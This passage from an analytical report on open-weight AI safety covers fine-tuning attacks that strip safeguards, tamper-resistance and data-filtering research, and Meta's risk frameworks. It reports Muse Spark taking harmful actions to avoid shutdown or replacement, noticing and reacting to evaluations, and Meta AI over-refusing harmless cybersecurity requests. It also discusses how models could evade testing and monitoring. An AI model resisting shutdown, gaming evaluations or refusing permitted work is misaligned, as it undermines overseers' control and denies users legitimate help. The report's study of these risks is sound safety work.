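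The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer these questions.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss with extra training beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Before the extra training, an existing open model scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

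Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The model's slight improvement on professional-level puzzles could have been due to chance, and it never beat o3. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

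OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and OpenAI released it. The test was much more informative than a refusal rate, but it had several limits:

- The training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking puzzles, for example, included no unknown flaws in real software.
- The software around the model was basic, and better software might have improved its results.
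- The researchers did not put back the biological material that OpenAI had removed from the model's first training.
- Most of the biology tests used harmless questions about skills that an attacker would need, so they measured the danger indirectly.
- The other open models had no such extra training, so their own worst cases could be higher than the comparison suggests.

Comparing gpt-oss with untrained rivals may have made it look more dangerous than it was, but that is the safer kind of error. The basic software used in the test is a more serious problem because people will keep the model for years. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed long tasks badly, a later program that handled this for the model could change the result without changing the weights.

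*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing any open weights. It also warns that fine-tuning is only one way to change a model. People can also delete some of its weights, merge it with another model, or train a new model on its answers, and current safeguards typically fail against all of these changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that many users won't need to change the weights, because they can interfere with the model's internal calculations while it runs, which takes far fewer resources.

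### Training a model to resist retraining

Could Meta make a safeguard that survives all this? Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack during training:

1. Disrupt the way the model processes text about a dangerous subject, so that it can no longer use what it knows.
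2. Fine-tune the model briefly, as an attacker would, to bring that knowledge back.
3. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.
5. Repeat the last three steps, 750 times in the main experiments.

The adjustment in step 4 tries to make this total as small as possible:

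total = a × (what attackers recover, on average) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The researchers choose the weights a and b. A larger a gives more protection, and a larger b preserves more of the model's usefulness. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to fill the model with random numbers, which would make it useless to everyone, including attackers.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. The questions are harmless in themselves but require the kind of expertise that a weapon maker would need. The researchers then attacked the biology version with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. (A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

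| Version of Llama 3 8B | Dangerous biology before attack | Average after attacks | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the knowledge that RMU had hidden. TAR kept most of it hidden, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 13 points. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR version and 72.5 percent against the ordinary Llama 3.

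#### A second look at the results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the attacks on an updated TAR model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the other raised the biology score to about 45 percent. Qi and Wei's team used the same code and settings but ran each attack five times, with different random choices in the training. The best run of each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score.

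An average success rate understates the risk because an attacker can keep the best result from several attempts. An attack that works in one run out of three has about an 87 percent chance of working at least once in five independent runs. After one success, the attacker can share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it.

Small changes to the training settings made the attacks even more reliable. An earlier TAR model's score rose from about 25 to more than 45 percent without any attack, when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. The updated model no longer had this problem, but it produced nonsense in reply to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama 3. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps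 because the new training had damaged the old refusals.

Qi and colleagues wanted developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard resists, and compared this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open. The researchers did not conclude that work on safeguards is useless. A safeguard that survives ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning would help the bank with its customer letters, even if a determined attacker could remove it.

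Language models still have no standard rating of this kind. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that defences are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open models.

### Leaving dangerous material out

TAR tries to block access to knowledge the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept such knowledge out of the initial training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about weapons-relevant biology.

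Their filter worked in two stages. A program first looked for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed about 90 percent of documents without further checks. A small classifier then read each document that contained at least two of the words and decided whether to remove it. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 percent of the total.

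The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects, while earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid another safeguard that the researchers tried.

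The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at around $200, about what it cost to remove Llama 2-Chat's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and thought that finding good training material would be the main obstacle. Even the harmless questions and texts of WMDP had cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material might be much harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

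Filtering has other limits:

- The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the missing information, so a model with a search tool could get round its own ignorance. In that case, though, the user could also search without the model.
- A second safeguard, added after training, blocked most such answers, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with the information in the prompt.
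- Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, and poorly for general behaviour.
- The models were small, weak by the standards of 2025, and tested only with questions that have fixed answers.

Filtering is therefore a more promising defence against biological weapons than against fraud. A model needs no rare facts to write a convincing fake letter from a bank. Hacking probably falls in between, since much of the knowledge it requires is also used in ordinary programming.

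A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did no worse in biology than its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among the companies that had mentioned filtering for safety, and say that none of them had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

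#### Newer methods

Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words or pieces of words, so the model can still learn from the rest of a document. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents did, while doing less harm to the abilities researchers wanted to keep. Token-level filtering was also ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a leading method for making a trained model forget, and it worked better on larger models.

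All filters depend on finding the dangerous text, which is difficult in a collection of many millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) studies an alternative, which is to steer the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training so that the developer can then delete them. It cites earlier experiments in which this approach worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples, while ordinary filtering failed.

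In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and, during that training, also repeatedly trained it to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for that subject. Bringing a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. More suppression also somewhat harmed what the model was supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

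Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may respond differently to these methods, and developers can't easily apply them to an existing model because most require restarting its initial training. Meta could use them for its next open model, but they can't change the Llama weights that people have already downloaded.

### Does only the added risk count?

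Suppose testers find that a fine-tuned Llama can explain a dangerous procedure. That may matter little if a search engine explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

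1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, criminals already send fraudulent email in huge quantities, and spam filters and bank checks stop some of it whether a person or a model wrote it. A downloadable model adds to the risk if it makes these emails cheaper to produce, more convincing, or better at getting past those defences. A tester who reports only that the model agreed to write a fraudulent email has not reached step 4.

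This method is useful because it makes critics explain how a harm would come about. It is also why Meta let participants in its hacking study use a search engine before they used Llama. And it suits a single developer, who can't keep an ability from attackers by withholding a model no better than the ones they already have.

Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk of open models low in some cases, but concluded that for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was too weak to measure it. They did not find that open models add little risk in general. A developer who cites their argument still has to supply the missing evidence, and Meta's study was too small to rule out a large benefit to novices.

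The conclusion can also depend on which model is used for comparison. Two models with the same score may pose different risks if one can be downloaded and the other is a hosted service, whose operator can watch for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse, because an attacker might get similar help from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. This is a reasonable estimate of the most help an attacker could get from the service, but getting it would take more effort and carry a greater risk of being noticed than using a downloaded model.

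Comparing each release only with earlier open models can also hide small increases in risk that add up, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised about their own method. For example, if the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, experts score 80, and each new model scores 3 points more than the last, the tenth release will match the experts even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

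Meta partly avoids this problem in its framework. The framework covers only "net new" outcomes, which it defines as those that people could not bring about using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Because the comparison leaves AI out, it doesn't become more lenient each time another company releases a stronger model. Meta also tests comparable models and reports their results beside its own, so readers can see both how much a model adds and how dangerous it is in absolute terms. These two measures can lead to different decisions, especially for a company that releases one of the strongest open models and has few others to compare it with.

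## Deciding whether to release the weights

Before Meta published the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, it ran a second study of added risk alongside its hacking experiment. It wanted to know whether Llama 3 would help people plan an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the study:

1. Meta recruited people into teams of two. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields, while others had some training and practical experience.
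2. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining and producing the agent to turning it into a weapon and delivering it.
3. The comparison teams could use only the internet. The others had the internet and Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and look things up in hundreds of scientific papers.
4. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

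The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than the teams without it. This held when Meta looked separately at the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, and at chemical and biological attacks. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of helping people carry out such attacks.

The weapons study was better designed than the hacking study because its comparison teams never had the model. In the hacking study, everyone used the model second, so practice could have affected the result. Meta also ran a pilot to work out how many teams the weapons study needed, but it did not publish how many took part in the study, what they scored or how large an effect the study could have detected. Outsiders can therefore not estimate how large an effect it could have missed, as they can from the hacking study's published counts. Meta had good reason to keep the plans and the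 detailed scoring guide secret, since they might help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of teams.

A six-hour written exercise also can't show whether a plan would work in a laboratory, or what a group could do with the weights over a year.

### The 2025 framework

The study did not establish how much uplift would have been too much. In May 2024, Meta had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sets out when Meta would hold back a model or stop developing it (Meta, 2025).

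The framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, and only then turns to what a model can do. An outcome has to meet four conditions:

- Meta can describe a plausible way for it to happen.
- The harm would be catastrophic.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools and resources.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

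For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause it. In one scenario, a model takes over a company's network without human help and holds its data to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. The network is fully patched and follows the best security practices, and the attack costs far less than hiring criminals to do it. Meta then lists the abilities that a model would need and tests for them. If the model has them all, Meta investigates whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario. The answer determines the risk level:

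- **Critical:** The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.
- **High:** The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but would not make it possible. Meta does not release the model, limits access to a core research team and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
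- **Moderate:** The model gives no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

The word "uniquely" makes the condition very hard to meet, because if two companies' models could each guide the same attack, neither would do so uniquely. The high risk level covers some of these cases, since a model can give significant uplift without being the only one that does. The condition that an outcome be net new has a similar weakness. "Existing tools" could include a rival's AI model, so each release could make the next one look less new.

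Reaching the critical level did not necessarily end a project either. Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would write new scenarios about them and rate the model again. This makes some sense, since an attacker who can produce a poison but not spread it has not caused a catastrophe. But safety would then depend on Meta's estimate of the remaining barriers.

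None of the three levels has a numerical threshold. Meta wrote in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to measure uplift definitively, so senior managers would make the final assessment.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced this document on April 7, 2026, with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The two versions compare as follows.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
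|---|---|---|
| Fields | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test | Would the model uniquely enable a threat scenario? | Could the model substantially contribute to one? |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate risk | Release | Deploy |
| Meaning of "net new" | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and without general-purpose AI |
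| Target in the first cyber scenario | A network with the best security | A network with security typical of its kind |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Main safety publication | Research papers and model cards | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

The new main test is stricter. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, even if other models could do the same. Typical networks are also easier to break into than the best-protected ones, so a weaker model could meet the description. But Meta has not applied its new meaning of "net new" everywhere. It still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. Such a study could find no uplift from a dangerous model because the comparison group already had another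 dangerous model.

The actions in the April version sound much weaker than those in the first, but the change at the high level is smaller than the labels suggest. The first version already let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and the April version requires the same reduction before deployment.

The change at the critical level matters more. A model now reaches that level if continued development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting. The first version required a pause while Meta investigated. The April version's table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although Meta says elsewhere that it will continue only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate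 or lower. An employee or a regulator can see whether a company has stopped training a model, but Meta judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

#### Loss of control

The new field covers situations in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks at whether two means of control, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use, could fail, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. A model could defeat testing by recognising tests and behaving better in them, and could defeat monitoring by disabling a monitor or hiding its behaviour from it.

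Meta considers loss of control about equally likely for every kind of deployment. But when it publishes weights, it gives up the second means of control, because it can't monitor downloaded copies, however well the model behaves. Only the people who run a copy can monitor it, and the framework's tests don't show whether they will.

#### Who decides

The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards, and the Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out. Staff can report violations confidentially, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Naming the two posts is an improvement on "a leadership team" because outsiders know who is responsible.

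The Chief AI Officer is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September 2026, Constantin reported that the officer thought Meta was edging closer to OpenAI and Anthropic. The executive with the authority to judge a model safe can therefore also have a strong reason to launch it. Meta's board and an internal governance team provide oversight, but the framework doesn't require either to approve each release.

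### The cyber rule

Meta added numerical thresholds for some risks in the April version. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each task and rates its risk moderate or lower if it scores below 75 percent in every category of simple challenges. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and holds back the release until it has run the harder tests.

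Suppose all the challenges are equally hard, the attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability p. The model reaches the threshold when

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75

p = 1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent

A model that fails six times out of seven would therefore go on to the harder tests. A model that solved 70 percent of the challenges every time and never solved the rest would stay below the threshold, even though it would be more reliable on most tasks. A sensitive first test is a good choice because a false alarm only means some extra testing for Meta.

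Meta gives two examples of what a model would have to do to reach the high level. One is to complete at least one realistic attack on a company-sized network, within ten attempts and without setting off any alarms. The other is to produce working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

The first example is strict about success, because a single success is enough. With ten such networks and ten attempts at each, a model that succeeds in only 1 percent of attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The condition about alarms is much more lenient, because a model could take over every network in the suite and not meet this example if it set off an alarm each time. An alarm stops an attack only if someone responds in time, and a criminal with a downloaded model can choose victims who have nobody monitoring alarms at night.

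### The biology rule

Meta's example rule for biology uses BioTIER, a set of 501 questions on subjects such as dangerous pathogens and how people might make or modify them. The rule applies to models that Meta rates above moderate before adding safeguards. At least 80 percent of such a model's responses must be safe when it is not under attack, and at least 40 percent must be safe under every attack in a typical collection of jailbreaks.

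A model could therefore pass after giving unsafe answers to 100 questions when someone asks them plainly, and to 300 when someone uses the most effective jailbreak. An attacker can also try more than one. If five jailbreaks each failed on 40 percent of the questions, and their failures were independent, the share of questions on which all five failed would be

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent

That is about five questions out of 501. In practice, several jailbreaks would probably fail on some of the same questions, so the number would be higher, but it could not exceed 200.

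The 40 percent figure is easier to defend for a hosted model, where refusals are only one layer of protection. The operator can notice someone trying repeated jailbreaks to ask about pathogens, close the account and train the model against the jailbreaks that worked. Nobody can do this for a published model. A user can try any number of jailbreaks without being noticed, and one that works on the original file will work on every unchanged copy.

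The figure means almost nothing for a retrained copy, because retraining may have removed the refusals it measures. Meta allows for a higher threshold where the deployment increases the risk, but it gives no number for open weights.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Zuckerberg had already prepared people for a change of policy in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, without releasing its weights. Developers who had built projects on Llama's open weights were worried, according to *Life After Llama*.

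Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has the date April 28, 2026, twenty days after the launch. It gives these ratings:

| Field | Before safeguards | With safeguards, in Meta's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta adopted the new framework the day before it launched Muse Spark. It could have released the model under either version of the framework once safeguards had reduced the risk, but the old version's label for a high-risk model, "do not release", would have looked awkward at the launch.

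#### Weapons

On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's last Llama models, and 49.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored well above the experts. The knowledge tested also helps legitimate researchers, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would help with an attack.

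Meta therefore worked with Faculty, an AI company, to write 44 tasks about steps that usually stop attackers. Specialists drew up a scoring guide for each. An answer counted as possibly enabling if it earned at least half the points on average, and as likely enabling from 70 percent. Meta compared a version of Muse Spark trained without the usual safety measures with three open-weight models, which it did not name. These are the tasks on which Muse Spark and the best of the three reached at least the lower mark:

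| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Making and handling chemical agents | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Obtaining, producing and spreading biological agents | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These results are rough because the specialists sometimes disagreed about what a useful answer looked like, and the best open model graded all the answers, including its own. The models also had no internet access or other tools, so Meta described the scores as a lower limit on what the models could do.

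Meta rated Muse Spark high based on its absolute risk, as its own standard requires. On that basis, a reader of the table would conclude that both Muse Spark and the model attackers could already download are dangerous. A reader who counts only added risk could argue that publishing Muse Spark would have changed little, because the other model was about as helpful to attackers.

Meta then added safeguards to the app by training the model to refuse, detecting persistent misuse, and tracking what users did over longer periods. The complete system, Meta AI, responded safely to 98 percent of the BioTIER questions. Under each of five jailbreaks, it did so at least 92.6 percent of the time, far above the framework's 40 percent.

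Those rates can't be applied to the weights alone, because Meta measured them with protections running around the model. All five jailbreaks were also fixed in advance. Two added strings of characters calculated using other models, but a person with Muse Spark's weights could calculate strings for Muse Spark itself. In a separate test on a wide range of harmful requests, Meta used an attacker that adapted over several turns. The attacker succeeded against Muse Spark in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 81.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

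The extra protection made Meta AI less useful for some harmless work. Muse Spark on its own refused 11 percent of harmless cybersecurity requests in a chat, while Meta AI refused 30.3 percent in its standard mode.

#### Hacking and loss of control

On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, Muse Spark succeeded 65.4 percent of the time with a single attempt. Cybench is one of Meta's examples of a simple challenge, so the model may well have passed 75 percent with ten attempts. On harder tests, it solved about 70 percent of the individual steps of an attack when given them separately, but completed none of ten attacks on networks of several machines. Meta based its moderate rating largely on this gap. Better software around the model might help close the gap, as Naptime did for earlier models on simpler tasks.

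The results for loss of control were less reassuring than the rating. In one set of simulated situations, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, for instance to avoid being shut down or replaced. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 51.4 percent of the time. The framework's example of an acceptable result on this test is 50 percent or less, a limit that applies only to models that have reached certain abilities. This limit is too loose to give much confidence, because a model can meet it while misbehaving almost half the time, and two rivals scored zero.

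In 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks, Muse Spark's output also mentioned that the model might be under evaluation, compared with only 2 percent of samples from Meta's internal benchmarks. Meta found that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had informed the launch decision.

#### What the report left out

Meta did not test what would happen if an attacker retrained Muse Spark, because users had no access to the weights. People could use the model only in Meta's own products, without an API for connecting it to specialist software, so Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced experts develop new kinds of biological weapon.

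These were reasonable choices for a closed launch, and Meta promised new reports if it released the model in a substantially different way. It soon added a slower mode that works longer on each problem, and judged the same safeguards adequate for that mode in its June *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). It published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. Publishing the weights was a much bigger change than adding the slower mode or releasing version 1.1.

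### The open Muse models

In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He also thought restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. Muse Glimmer came out the same day.

Glimmer is a small model that Meta trained on Muse Spark's outputs. The safety notes in its model card, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, mention "standard alignment" for refusing harmful requests and a set of policies for agents. Meta's framework may not have required much more. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, or likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also applies to any model likely to match one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards.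 Muse Spark is such a model in biology, so Glimmer would be covered only if it had kept nearly all of Muse Spark's ability there. At 30 billion parameters, it probably hasn't, but Meta would have to test it to be sure.

#### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a harder case. It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, so probably at least as capable in biology as the version that Meta rated high in April. Meta reported that its results showed strong safeguards after the extra safety training. The model met the thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the company's new name for its rules. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

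Meta did not mention any test of altered weights in its announcement. The April framework requires Meta to train a model in the dangerous field before publishing the weights, so Meta should have such results if it kept that rule when it renamed the framework. It is unclear whether Meta kept the rule or ran the test.

The answer matters because of the earlier rating. Meta brought Muse Spark's risk down with refusals, filters and monitoring, and only the refusals go with a downloaded file. To justify a moderate rating for the open version under the April rules, Meta would need evidence for at least one of two claims:

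- **The model isn't dangerous enough even without refusals.** This would be surprising after the April result, unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge from the model or found a reason to revise its tests.
- **The refusals survive retraining.** This would be a major advance, since attackers have broken the published methods for making safeguards resistant, often at low cost.

Retraining a model with 816 billion parameters takes far more computing power than retraining a Llama 2 model did, so many people would be unable to do it. That requirement would not stop the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing. PyTorch also published tools for retraining Muse Spark Open on the day it came out, including support for reinforcement learning. Meta may have good evidence for its decision, but outsiders cannot check that decision from only a statement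 that the model met the thresholds.

An open model's full report should also come out before its weights. If a report on a hosted model comes out late, Meta can still act on the criticism by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but once weights are public, criticism can influence only the next release. Meta's April framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for promptly updating the preparedness report.

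#### The models that stayed closed

Three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model, without releasing its weights. It had also declined to say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's practice in the autumn of 2026 was thus to release a strong model's weights when it already had a better model to sell.

Meta may do this out of caution, since a company can learn about a model while it can still correct it, or for business reasons, since a rival can run a published model without paying Meta for access. Both motives lead to the same decision, so the releases don't show which matters more. Regulation gives Meta little extra reason to open its best models, at least in Europe. Constantin pointed out that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act doesn't cover frontier models.

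### Is wide access safer?

Meta's case for open weights is partly about who holds power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argued that concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions would be dangerous in itself, and that trusting an absolute power to be kind has not worked in the past. Chan reported that Zuckerberg included control by AI itself among the dangers. On this view, if many people have powerful tools, they can check one another.

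Meta's second argument, in both versions of its framework, is that outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. Llama's history supports this. Meta stopped recommending Llama 2-Chat's system prompt after outside tests and criticism, and other researchers showed how cheaply people could remove the model's refusals. Some of this research required access to the weights.

Critics have worried most about the lack of control after release. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained in 2023 that people could use the leaked LLaMA without any monitoring, and the same is true of the models Meta has published since. A balance of power also protects people only where defenders gain about as much from a model as attackers do. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw for a programmer who will fix it or a criminal who will exploit it. It is much less plausible for biological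 weapons, because a single group has to succeed only once and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

A hosted model can also reach many people, so a developer can keep weights private without limiting access to a few institutions. The benefit of open weights to users is independence from an operator, who can raise the price, change the model, read their requests or cut them off. A downloaded copy protects anyone who has it from all of this, including someone planning an attack.

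Meta's framework has options between releasing the weights to everyone and withholding them. If a model is very good at finding security flaws, Meta may offer it first to defenders, such as large software companies and widely used open-source projects. Meta is also interested in giving trusted scientists a version with fewer restrictions on biology and chemistry. Both groups would get the abilities they need without Meta giving those abilities to everyone. But Meta would choose whom to trust, which is close to the concentration of power that Zuckerberg warns about.

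Meta can also delay releasing the weights. It gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users before the main launch, and Muse Spark 1.2 was in use as a hosted model for at least nine weeks before its weights came out. During such a period, Meta can learn how ordinary users misuse a model and which jailbreaks they find, but not what people will do by retraining it, which requires the weights.

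## After the download: licences, altered models and reported misuse

Once people have downloaded a model, Meta can't take it back or see what they do with it. It can still hold them to a licence and ask websites to remove copies that break its terms. Governments can also put legal duties on Meta and on companies that change its models. These measures work much better against a company that can be identified than against someone who shares files under a pseudonym.

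### The Llama licence

Llama is free for most users, but they have to accept a licence and an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the policy part of the contract, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids illegal uses and many dangerous ones, including terrorism, child exploitation, fraud, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also covers lesser abuses, such as fake reviews. Developers must tell their users about any known dangers in their AI system, and they must not connect Llama to tools designed to produce unlawful content.

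Anyone who distributes Llama must keep Meta's copyright notice with it, and anyone who uses Llama to make another model and distributes it must start the new model's name with "Llama". These rules help Meta trace a model's origin only if the publisher follows them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7 percent of downloads were of models at least two rounds of changes away from the original. Someone who downloads a Llama model altered this many times may never have dealt with Meta.

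Two terms limit who can get a licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out has to ask Meta for a separate licence, according to IntuitionLabs' comparison of model licences. Companies and individuals based in the European Union cannot license the Llama 4 models that accept images, although Europeans may use finished products that contain them.

Meta asks people to report violations and other problems. It has a public GitHub page for faults in the model, a form for risky answers and a separate channel for bugs. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the files and stop using them. Meta could also go to court. But it usually has to find out who is using a model, and how, before it can do either.

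| Term | What Meta has to find out to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Who runs the copy and what they do with it |
| Copyright notice and model name | Which model an unlabelled copy came from, and who published it |
| Warning users of known dangers | What the developer knew |
| Separate licence above 700 million users | How many users a company has |
| No Llama 4 image models for EU companies | Where the company is based |
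| Deleting the files when a licence ends | Who has copies, and whether they kept any |

The 700-million-user clause is the easiest to enforce because few companies are that large and all of them are well known. The ban on fraud is much harder to enforce, since someone who gets a fraudulent letter can't tell which model wrote it.

### A Chinese military chatbot

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military work. The six researchers, who had described it in a paper that June, came from three institutions, two of which are part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, according to The Japan Times' version of the report (2024). They wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

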